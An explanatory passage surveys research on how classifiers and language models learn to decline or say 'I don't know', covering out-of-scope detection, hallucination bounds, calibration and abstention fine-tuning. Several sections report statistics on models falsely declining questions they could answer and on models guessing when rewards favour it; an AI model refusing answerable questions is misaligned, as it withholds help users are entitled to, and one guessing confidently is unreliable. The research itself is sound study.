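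Encoders like BERT have not improved much on this test. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier (a close relative of BERT) with the extra label caught 58.1% of out-of-scope requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small chat model, caught 85.6% without training on the task, given only the list of labels and permission to answer "out of scope". It also wrongly declined more often. The reported scores imply that about 84% of its "out of scope" answers were correct, compared with 98% of RoBERTa's. Its accuracy on supported requests was 89.2%, compared with 96.0% for RoBERTa.

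An extra label and a threshold can work better together. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, the threshold that kept Jev's errors on supported requests near 5% let through 31% of unsupported ones. Adding an "out of scope" option and choosing a new threshold in the same way reduced this to 19.5%, while Jev still routed 92.5% of supported requests. But four of the open decision models chose the option for at most 16.5% of unsupported requests.

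Other recent methods are designed to avoid collecting unsupported requests by hand. *DROID* (2025) trains the extra label on unrelated text and artificial outliers, then adds a threshold. It makes the outliers by blending the internal representations of requests from different categories. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) creates its examples by removing the correct label from the list of choices. "My parcel hasn't arrived" becomes an example of "none of these" if the only choices are billing and returns. A language model trained this way then handles the requests on which an ordinary classifier is uncertain. The deer question would never reach the language model, because the classifier is confident about that one.

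Thresholds are easier to adjust later than trained abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that moving a threshold gives a range of trade-offs between coverage and risk, while a model trained to abstain usually has one fixed balance. BERT's SQuAD system is more flexible because it scores "no answer", so its designers can change $\tau$ without retraining.

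### Is the doubt about the question or the model?

If a paragraph doesn't name the treaty a question asks about, that is true whichever model reads it, and anyone can check it. Low confidence depends on the model, and a better model might give a probability of 0.99 to its answer to a question that leaves another model unsure. A model can also be very sure that a question has no answer, or unsure about one whose answer is plain to any human reader.

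Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0 to see whether practice with unanswerable questions would make it better at declining when it was likely to be wrong. It made almost no difference. When their second model decided when to decline, the area under the curve of risk against coverage, where lower is better, went from 18.47 to 18.38. They also tested the reverse, treating low confidence in BERT trained on the original SQuAD as a sign that a question was unanswerable. This scored 53.1 with BERT's top probability and 54.0 with the second model, barely above the 48.9 for always declining.

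These results make sense given how the questions differ. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 look very much like the answerable ones, so a model trained only on answerable questions will probably be about as confident on both. The questions from other collections look unlike the training questions, but BERT can still answer many of them.

Knowing the source of the doubt would help the shop choose a response. If a message concerns all three teams, the shop could ask the customer which problem to deal with first, but for the Peru question it should explain that it only handles orders. *CHASE* (2026) argues that a single confidence score doesn't show whether the doubt comes from ordinary error, unfamiliar data or missing evidence. It presents a selective classifier that compares competing explanations instead.

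### Would a model of the inputs help?

In principle, a generative model of customer messages could solve the deer problem. It would estimate each message's probability, $p(x)$, and the shop would decline very improbable messages before they reached the classifier. Researchers had proposed this kind of filter by 1994.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on pictures in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, then measured the probability it assigned to new pictures from that collection and to pictures of house numbers. The results were in bits per dimension, where lower means more probable. The new CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each picture consists of 3,072 values, so the difference was about 3,300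 bits per picture. A filter that rejected improbable pictures would have thrown out the animals and vehicles and kept the house numbers.

The same error occurred in two other kinds of generative model, including PixelCNN, which predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. It also occurred with other pairs of image collections, but not always in both directions. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probabilities to the animals and vehicles than to house numbers. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to the average and spread of the pixel values. Roughly speaking, a picture with little variation is easy to predict, so it can get a high probability even if nothing like it appeared in training.

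Even if such a filter recognised every unfamiliar input, it could reject many that the model would have answered correctly. In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, BERT answered between 40% and 48% of questions correctly on four of the five unfamiliar collections.

Nalisnick and colleagues studied only pictures, so their results don't show how often models of text fail in this way. But a text's probability depends on its length as well as how familiar it is. Each extra word multiplies the probability by another number below one, so a long complaint about a lost parcel will usually be much less probable than "thank you very much". Correcting for length would help, but a stock phrase could still score higher than an unusually worded complaint that the delivery team needs to see.

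## Does a language model learn to say "I don't know" from pretraining alone?

A base model can decline to answer only by writing words such as "I don't know", which it generates one token at a time, like any other text. It has no extra label or threshold for declining.

### How "I don't know" gets its probability

A language model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text before it. Suppose a base model has to continue the text "Question: In what year did Marguerite Oldacre-Finch die? Answer:". Its training text contained many questions like this followed by a year and very few followed by an admission of ignorance. So it gives "18", the first half of a year, a probability of 0.5, and gives "I" only 0.02. After "I", it gives "don't" a probability of 0.4, and after that, it gives "know" 0.9. The probability of "I don't know" is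 then

$$0.02 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.0072$$

The model has no information about which year is right, so suppose it spreads the 0.5 evenly over the hundred ways to complete "18". Each year from 1800 to 1899 gets 0.005, which makes "I don't know" more probable than any single year. But the model will almost never write it, because most of its uncertainty is about the second token, and by then it has already started writing a year. If the program takes the highest-scoring token at each step, the answer starts with "18" and continues as a year. If it draws tokens at random, it writes "I don't know" about once in 140 tries.

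Unlike BERT's question-answering system, a base model does all this without comparing its confidence with a threshold.

The probability of 0.02 for "I" depends heavily on the kind of document the prompt resembles. Lists of questions and answers mostly come from quizzes and study guides, whose writers knew the answers. People who don't know an answer rarely write that down. "I don't know" is a more common reply in court transcripts, so a prompt laid out like a transcript would probably make that reply more likely. But it might do so for the question about the capital of Peru as well as the one about the cartographer.

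### Why fitting the text leads to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining pushes a model toward plausible false statements, or *hallucinations*, even if its training text contains no errors. Their proof shows that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. They argue separately that, after pretraining, common ways of grading models reward guessing.

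The sorting task, which they call Is-It-Valid, works as follows. Half of the examples are valid texts from the same source as the training data, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1". The other half are errors picked uniformly at random, such as a wrong birthday for Colin Merivale. An abstention like "I don't know Zdan's birthday" counts as valid. Any base model can do this task without further training. If there are $|E|$ possible errors and the model gives a text $x$ the probability $\hat{p}(x)$, it labels the text valid when

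$$\hat{p}(x) > \frac{1}{|E|}$$

In other words, a text passes if the model is more likely to write it than someone picking errors at random would be to pick any particular one. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of examples that this rule gets wrong, $\text{err}$ the share of errors in what the model writes, and $|V|$ the number of valid texts. Then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

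The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small after pretraining. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training should already have done it.

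The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. An error above the threshold makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the sorting task, but the model writes it with probability greater than $1/|E|$. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the sorting error, which explains the factor of 2.

The model fails to recognise a valid text when it gives that text a probability below the threshold. When $\delta$ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. Most of this probability goes to errors, because each valid text below the threshold gets at most $1/|E|$ and together they can't account for much of the total.

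### Birthdays and the singleton rate

The bound is most useful for facts that follow no pattern. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out the next person's. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a calibrated model must make errors about such facts. The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and can abstain.

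The key quantity is the *singleton rate*, $sr$, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, $N$. If the data contains 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining data didn't contain that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that is absent from the training data. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.

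A model that matches the source has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess the dates, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong. With at least 99% probability, the exact bound is

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, here 364. With 100 million statements, this gives $0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 - \delta$, or about 18% minus $\delta$. With a million statements it would be only about 8% minus $\delta$, and with a thousand the bound would be negative and so tell us nothing. The usual summary, that the error rate is at least the singleton rate, is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also proved that the bound is nearly as high as it could be: some calibrated method would get at most about 20.1% wrong in this example.

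The singleton rate explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since each one appears many times in the training data. It doesn't explain all false statements. Books and articles usually also appear in many places, such as web pages, CVs and reference lists, but models are known for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a version of the paper published in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would.

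### How a model can escape the bound

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, because abstentions count as valid. Suppose 2% of replies in the real text are abstentions. This model's sorting rule rejects every real answer. Real answers make up 98% of the valid half of the examples, so the rule gets 49% of all examples wrong. Doubling this gives 98%, but $\delta$ is also 98%, because all of the model's output is above the threshold, compared with 2% of the real text. The two terms cancel, and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

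Pretraining would not produce such a model, because the model would give zero probability to 98% of the replies in the text, and the loss on each of those replies would be infinite.

A more sensible model would give the birthdays it had learned and abstain on the rest. It would also escape the bound, but it would write "I don't know" far more often than people do in its training text. If 20% of the text consists of birthdays it never saw, $\delta$ would be about 20%. The *Nature* version concludes that a well-trained chat model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

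Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the problem, and Kalai and colleagues allow for "ample abstentions" in their proof. A model can learn from the text to abstain about Zdan's birthday without learning to abstain about everyone else whose birthday is missing from its data.

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. If either assumption fails, the error rate could well be higher. The theorem also assumes that the training data consists of questions and replies like the ones the model will later handle, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. And many facts aren't as arbitrary as birthdays. A model can use the style of a cartographer's name to narrow down when the cartographer probably died, even if it can't get the exact year.

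The definition of an error also depends on the version of the theory. According to *Innovation* (2026), Kalai and Vempala's original framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the training text could contain it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating if it stated a true fact that Wikipedia leaves out. The later version lets the researcher decide which texts are errors.

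Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The *Nature* version reports that later experiments largely support the link between errors, singletons and calibration.

### Can a base model tell which answers are right?

A base model could still contain information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the classic study of this. It tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, almost all of them base models. The models are small and old by today's standards, but the methods are still useful.

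The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When the last option was replaced with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't fix this. The models could compare specific answers, but they were bad at using the option that rejects them all.

Asking about one answer at a time worked better. The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability of "(A)" *P(True)*. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and its calibration improved further on short-answer tasks if the prompt also showed other answers the model had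 given to the same question. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

Kadavath's team also trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. They called this probability *P(IK)*, for "I know". They had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label.

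The table shows how often the largest model gave a higher P(IK) to a question it usually got right than to one it usually got wrong (chance is 50%).

| Task | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Completing a story | 61% | 85% |
| Writing Python functions | 69% | 88% |
| School maths problems (never in training) | 62% | 75% |

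The signal carried over to new tasks, but not very well. On story completion, the model trained only on trivia gave low scores to almost everything.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%.

A high P(IK) might mean only that a question is easy for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. The first model's P(IK) averaged 46% on trivia questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the second got right. The second model's P(IK) averaged 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the first got right. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the gap is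 small, at about six percentage points, and much of what P(IK) measures is probably general difficulty.

The researchers trained the models to produce P(IK), so it's also hard to know how much of the skill came from pretraining. P(True) needs no such training, but it does need a well-chosen prompt.

### What happens when a base model answers 50 times?

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by asking it each question 50 times, drawing tokens at random. They grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. This didn't require training the model or asking it about its answers. The model's confidence would be 98% if 49 of its 50 answers to the Peru question were "Lima", and 8% if the most common year it gave for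 the cartographer's death came up 4 times.

The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, one of which was chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, though they got fewer answers right. Chat models were often overconfident.

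Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with much the same reasoning that Kalai's team used for $\delta$. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by slightly lowering the probability of its most likely answers, so pretraining should teach it to do this if the correction is easy to learn. But the correction requires the network to have some internal estimate of how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. The researchers proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no such correction would reduce its loss. They have only partial proofs for the rest of the argument.

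If the explanation is right, calibration should fail when a model can't predict its own answer in advance. Base models did become underconfident when they reasoned step by step through maths problems. On school maths, their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it less often than that accuracy warranted.

All four sets consist of questions with answers, so these results don't show how base models respond to questions about invented people. A model could give the same wrong year 40 times out of 50, perhaps because it had confused the cartographer with someone real. Calibrated models can also make many errors. When a calibrated model has 30% confidence in its most common answer, that answer is wrong 70% of the time, and a reader who sees only one reply can't tell how much the other 49 would have varied.

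### Whose ignorance does the text record?

Pretraining gives a model the words "I don't know" and a usable signal of when its answers are unreliable. Researchers have also found signs inside base models of whether a name is familiar. But pretraining does little to connect the words to the model's own uncertainty, because an "I don't know" in the training text is about what the writer didn't know. If someone on a forum says they don't know the capital of Peru, the model reduces its loss by predicting "I don't know", even though it could have produced "Lima". It also reduces its loss by guessing a date when an obituary gives the date of death of someone absent from its earlier training data.

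The cases where pretraining text says "unknown" probably overlap somewhat with the cases where a model lacks information. Reference works are more likely to write "date of death unknown" about obscure people, and models also tend to have less information about them. But the wording of the prompt can also strongly affect whether a model answers "Unknown". In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 gave "Unknown" a much higher probability when the prompt listed it as an option.

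Someone can use a base model's signal by collecting 50 answers or asking for P(True), then applying a threshold like the ones for classifiers. To get the model to write "I don't know" by itself, developers can train it on examples where those words follow questions it gets wrong.

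## How does instruction tuning teach a model to decline?

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, except that it usually counts only the tokens of the example reply. Each of these tokens adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns it.

Suppose a developer adds an example that answers the question about the cartographer's death with "I don't know". The base model gave "I" a probability of only 0.02, so that token adds 3.9 to the loss, compared with 0.9 for "don't" and 0.1 for "know". Most of the loss that training reduces therefore comes from the first token, where the base model used to start writing a year. If enough such examples raise the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the model gives the whole reply a probability of 0.85.

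Teaching the model when to say "I don't know" is harder, because the loss contains no term for what the model knows. If "I don't know" is the reply to a random fifth of the training questions, a model that hasn't memorised the examples can do no better than give that reply a probability of about 0.2 after every question, including the one about Peru. It can do better only if the questions with this reply have something in common, which depends on how the developers chose them.

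### Whose knowledge do the replies reflect?

The people who write example replies use what they know themselves or can look up. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, argued in a lecture at UC Berkeley in April 2023 that this can teach a model to make things up. (Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* is a podcast episode of the lecture.)

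The Decoder, a news site about AI, explained the argument with two example questions. The first is what genre Star Wars belongs to, and the reply is "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example trains it to answer with facts it has learned. The second is what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called, and the reply is "Solo". This reply is correct, but if the fact was missing from the pretraining text, the example trains the model to give a title without any basis for it.

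Fine-tuning can also teach a model to decline questions it could answer, if labellers write "I don't know" in reply to them. Labellers can't easily avoid either mistake, because they don't know what information the network contains. Having a stronger model write the replies doesn't help. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more.

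Schulman recommended including examples that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error. But he thought imitation would teach a model only how to do these things, and that learning when to do them would take reinforcement learning. Later experiments suggest that imitation can also partly teach a model when to do them, if developers first measure what the model knows.

### What happens when a model learns new facts?

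Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first half of Schulman's argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they tried each one with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they collected the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions.

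They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts, keeping the total number of examples the same. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when its accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned only a few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned every example, and the unknown ones had done real harm. A simple formula fitted the results well:

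$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the total number of examples. If half the examples are known and half are unknown, a model that has learned all the known ones and a tenth of the unknown ones should get about 40.1% of test questions right. Its predicted accuracy falls to 36.4% once it has learned all the examples.

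The damage was greatest when Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts. They looked at test questions that the original model had answered correctly with every set of worked examples. The fine-tuned model got 95.6% of these right when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

Schulman was worried about a model guessing when it lacks a fact, but here the model got worse at recalling facts it already had. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises work by Sun and colleagues that offers one possible reason. Once a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

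Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, found a smaller drop in accuracy when they fine-tuned a chat model, Llama 2 Chat 13B, on correct answers to 8,000 trivia questions. The model was very unlikely to know roughly a quarter of those answers. After the fine-tuning, it scored 87.7% on 1,000 easy questions, all of which it had previously answered correctly.

### What does a model fall back on?

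Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested Schulman's claim about guessing more directly. They reasoned that pretraining gives a network useful links between familiar questions and their answers, which fine-tuning can build on. For unfamiliar questions it has few such links. The easiest way to reduce the loss on those is to learn one "blind guess", a single distribution of replies that does as well as possible across all of them:

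$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} -\log P(y_i)$$

The best blind guess matches the mix of replies in the unfamiliar examples. If those examples give the correct years in which a hundred obscure people died, the blind guess is a spread of plausible years. If every reply is "I don't know", the blind guess is "I don't know" too. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess for any unfamiliar question.

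The first test used multiple-choice exam questions and Llama 2 7B, a base model. In one version of the training data, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the fine-tuned model came to giving B and C a 50% probability each.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model on three versions of TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. When the training data gave the correct answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the training data gave "I don't know" as the reply to unfamiliar questions, the model instead declined more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third version had the same number of "I don't know" replies but assigned them to questions at random,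 and the resulting model's rate of declining didn't depend on familiarity. The effect therefore depends on pairing these replies with questions the model finds unfamiliar, not just on how many there are.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning. They gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options is then worth

$$0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$$

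on average. When abstaining also earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when it earned 0, the model abstained.

Earlier studies found that networks without pretraining also drift toward a fixed prediction on strange inputs. But the shop's classifier could only drift toward some mix of billing, delivery and returns, while a language model can fall back on any reply in its training examples.

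### Matching the replies to the model

Developers can therefore teach a model to decline by attaching "I don't know" to the questions that this particular model gets wrong. Three groups published versions of this method between November 2023 and January 2024. They used Llama models that are now long out of date, so their numbers are history rather than a guide to current chat models. The usual procedure is:

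1. Take thousands of questions with known answers and have the model answer each one, often ten times.
2. Count how many of its answers are correct.
3. Choose how many must be correct for the question to count as known.
4. For each known question, use one of the model's own correct answers as the example reply. For the others, use a sentence such as "I am not sure what the answer is".
5. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

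The threshold in step 3 has a large effect. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) normally required all ten answers to be correct, while Yang and colleagues required only one in ten for their basic method. A question that the model got right six times out of ten would therefore be paired with "I don't know" in the first study and with a correct answer in the second.

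Cheng and colleagues started with Llama 2 Chat 7B, which almost never declined. They fine-tuned it on TriviaQA questions, then tested it on 11,313 others. They also tried training it on examples that they had built around what two other models, Mistral and Baichuan 2, could answer. The table gives percentages of all test questions:

| Source of the "I don't know" labels | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | Wrong answers |
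|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 28.6 | 46.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 50.7 | 27.7 | 3.3 |
| Baichuan 2 | 8.9 | 53.1 | 36.4 | 1.7 |

The original model knew the answers to 45% of the test questions, counting a question as known only if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten. After training on its own labels, the model declined 84% of the questions it didn't know, but also 43% of those it did. The true rate at which it wrongly declines is arguably higher, because a question it had answered correctly nine times out of ten counted as unknown.

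The results with borrowed labels support the second half of Schulman's argument, that examples based on someone else's knowledge can teach a model to withhold its own. With Baichuan 2's labels, the model declined to answer 81% of the questions it knew the answers to. Some of this is probably due to how many "I don't know" replies the borrowed data contained, rather than which questions they were paired with.

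Preference training reduced the excess caution. Cheng and colleagues trained the model to prefer its correct answer over an abstention when it knew the answer, and an abstention over its wrong answer when it didn't. Correct answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of all questions, while correct abstentions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. Telling the original model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know produced 37.4% correct answers and 29.6% correct abstentions.

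Yang and colleagues also tried giving the model more detailed information about its own reliability. In one version, the example answers began with a statement of confidence that matched how often the model had been right. In another, they kept all ten attempts at each question as separate examples and replaced only the wrong answers with abstentions. A question the model got right nine times out of ten then appeared nine times with a correct answer and once with "I don't know". The model trained this way declined 68% of the TriviaQA questions it couldn't answer, compared with 48% for the basic method. But it also declined 16% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, up from 10%.

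The main method in *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" if the base model got the question right in a single attempt, or "I am unsure" if it didn't. The resulting model hedges when it is unsure, but it still gives an answer.

They also tested a version that replaces the answer with an abstention. On a set of simple facts about people, places and companies, LLaMA 13B trained this way answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. The base model had answered 41.5% of all the questions correctly. From the reported figures, it had correctly answered only one in eight of the questions the new model declined, so false abstentions look fairly rare.

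A model given ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers answered every question and got 66.5% right. The abstaining model answered only 44%, so the questions it declined but the ordinary model got right must make up at least 22% of the total. Fine-tuning apparently helped the model produce many facts that the base model hadn't given on its first attempt. Step 2 can therefore mark a question as unknown when the model only needed practice with that kind of question.

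### Which examples teach abstention?

Most developers instead use large mixtures of instructions, in which replies that decline are scattered among many other kinds. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples in such a mixture that affect abstention. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 training data.

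They ranked the examples with *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They first collected 300 questions that have no good answer, most of them unanswerable or based on a false premise, and wrote a short abstention for each. Let $f(\theta)$ be the average log-probability per token that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to these abstentions. The influence of example $i$, with loss $L_i$, is

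$$I_i = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

$-H^{-1}\nabla L_i$ is the direction in which the parameters would move if example $i$ had slightly more weight. $H$ measures the curvature of the total training loss, and Luo and colleagues had to approximate it. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ gives the effect of that move on the abstentions. If the result is positive, giving the example more weight should make abstentions more likely.

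For each model, the 1,600 examples with the highest scores form the "helpful" group and the 1,600 with the lowest form the "harmful" group. Each group is 2.5% of the data. In one helpful example, the prompt asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply declines because she is fictional. In a harmful one, the prompt asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the reply confidently compares them.

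They then changed one group of examples and retrained each model from its base version. They deleted the group, doubled its weight, or kept its questions and rewrote the replies. To encourage abstention, they used 80 general-purpose sentences such as "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question". To discourage it, they used 20 sentences that agree to help, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

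Deleting or doubling the weight of the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction. Trying other weights or changing the number of examples to 800 or 3,200 didn't reveal a clear pattern. Rewriting the replies moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and rewriting more of them generally had a larger effect. The table shows the results of rewriting replies as abstentions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and the second is the percentage of its abstentions that were correct:

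| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35 / 66 | 39 / 66 | 43 / 63 | 49 / 62 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48 / 75 | 48 / 67 | 56 / 69 | 63 / 64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42 / 73 | 47 / 72 | 63 / 66 | 49 / 72 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47 / 77 | 50 / 73 | 60 / 71 | 63 / 68 |

Rewriting the selected examples always increased abstention more than rewriting random ones, so the influence scores did identify useful examples to rewrite. Many of the selected questions arguably shouldn't be answered by a model, but some of the original replies answered them anyway. Replacing the reply in an example like the one about music with an abstention trains the model to decline instead of answer, while deleting the example only removes one of 64,000.

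The models didn't get much better at deciding when to abstain, though. Judging from the scores, OLMo 2 7B with rewritten "harmful" examples made about one new false abstention for every new correct one. That is better than adding abstentions at random, which would have produced about two false ones for each correct one. But the model's overall share of correct decisions stayed at 70%, and in most of the other cases that share changed by less than two percentage points.

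The deletion experiments count against the conclusion that Luo and colleagues found where abstention comes from. If a model's abstention depended mainly on the 1,600 most helpful examples, it should have abstained less without them, but it didn't do so reliably. Perhaps many other examples teach the same thing, or perhaps some of the behaviour comes from pretraining, which the researchers didn't vary. The rewriting experiments show that changing a small part of the data is enough to shift the behaviour, but not that those examples produced it in the first place.

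Luo and colleagues also didn't check whether each model could answer the questions whose replies they rewrote. They chose the questions for their effect on abstention and gave them general-purpose replies. So we can learn much more from their experiment about declining questions that have no good answer than about declining questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

### Does the model learn about its own ignorance?

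A model that has learned to decline might be responding to its own lack of information, or it might just have learned to recognize features of hard questions. Models often give wrong answers to questions that contain obscure names or ask for exact dates, so either approach would work on questions like those in training. Testing the model on new kinds of questions should help show which one it learned.

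Yang and colleagues trained their models on TriviaQA only, then tried them on real Google searches, on questions about scientific papers from 2023 that the model couldn't have seen, and on the 1,000 easy questions. In the table, "declined" is the percentage declined among questions that the model couldn't answer, and "false" is the percentage declined among those it had answered correctly before training:

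| Method | TriviaQA: declined / false | Google searches: declined / false | 2023 papers: declined | Easy questions: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 34 / 13 | 20 / 5 | 29 | 2 |
| Basic method | 48 / 10 | 31 / 10 | 34 | 8 |
| Answers with confidence in words | 59 / 11 | 51 / 14 | 80 | 4 |
| All ten attempts kept | 68 / 16 | 65 / 24 | 86 | 9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that their models respond to whether a question is known and don't rely on a shortcut specific to TriviaQA. The low rates of false abstention on easy questions support this, since a model that had learned to decline more often regardless of the question would have declined many of those too. But the basic method transferred poorly, and the method that declined most often produced noticeably more false abstentions on Google searches. The questions about papers are weaker evidence because they all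 concern one distinctive subject, and a model could decline them for that reason alone.

In Cheng and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned model declined 84% of the unknown questions in TriviaQA and 72% of those in a set of Google searches. It also declined 98% of questions about invented entities, but the original model declined 92% of these when the prompt allowed it to.

With the abstaining version of R-Tuning, LLaMA 13B declined 99.9% of questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of the "Leogoteo", an animal that doesn't exist. But the test contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%, and this model also declined more than half of ordinary factual questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers doesn't always make a model less likely to decline. On the same test, it lowered the share of questions declined from 4.8% to 2.4% for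 LLaMA 13B but raised it from 2.0% to 20.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

Luo and colleagues found that their gains were mostly limited to the kinds of question they had targeted. On questions that leave out necessary information, rewriting the selected examples often helped less than rewriting random ones. They also cite earlier findings that abstention training often transfers poorly to new subjects and that fine-tuning can even reduce abstention.

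The best evidence that models learn more than a surface pattern is the experiment in which Kang and colleagues attached "I don't know" to random questions. It shows that a model can detect something that correlates with its own unfamiliarity with a question. But questions unfamiliar to one model are often hard for other models too, so the model may be detecting general difficulty instead. Kadavath's team had the same problem with their P(IK) scores.

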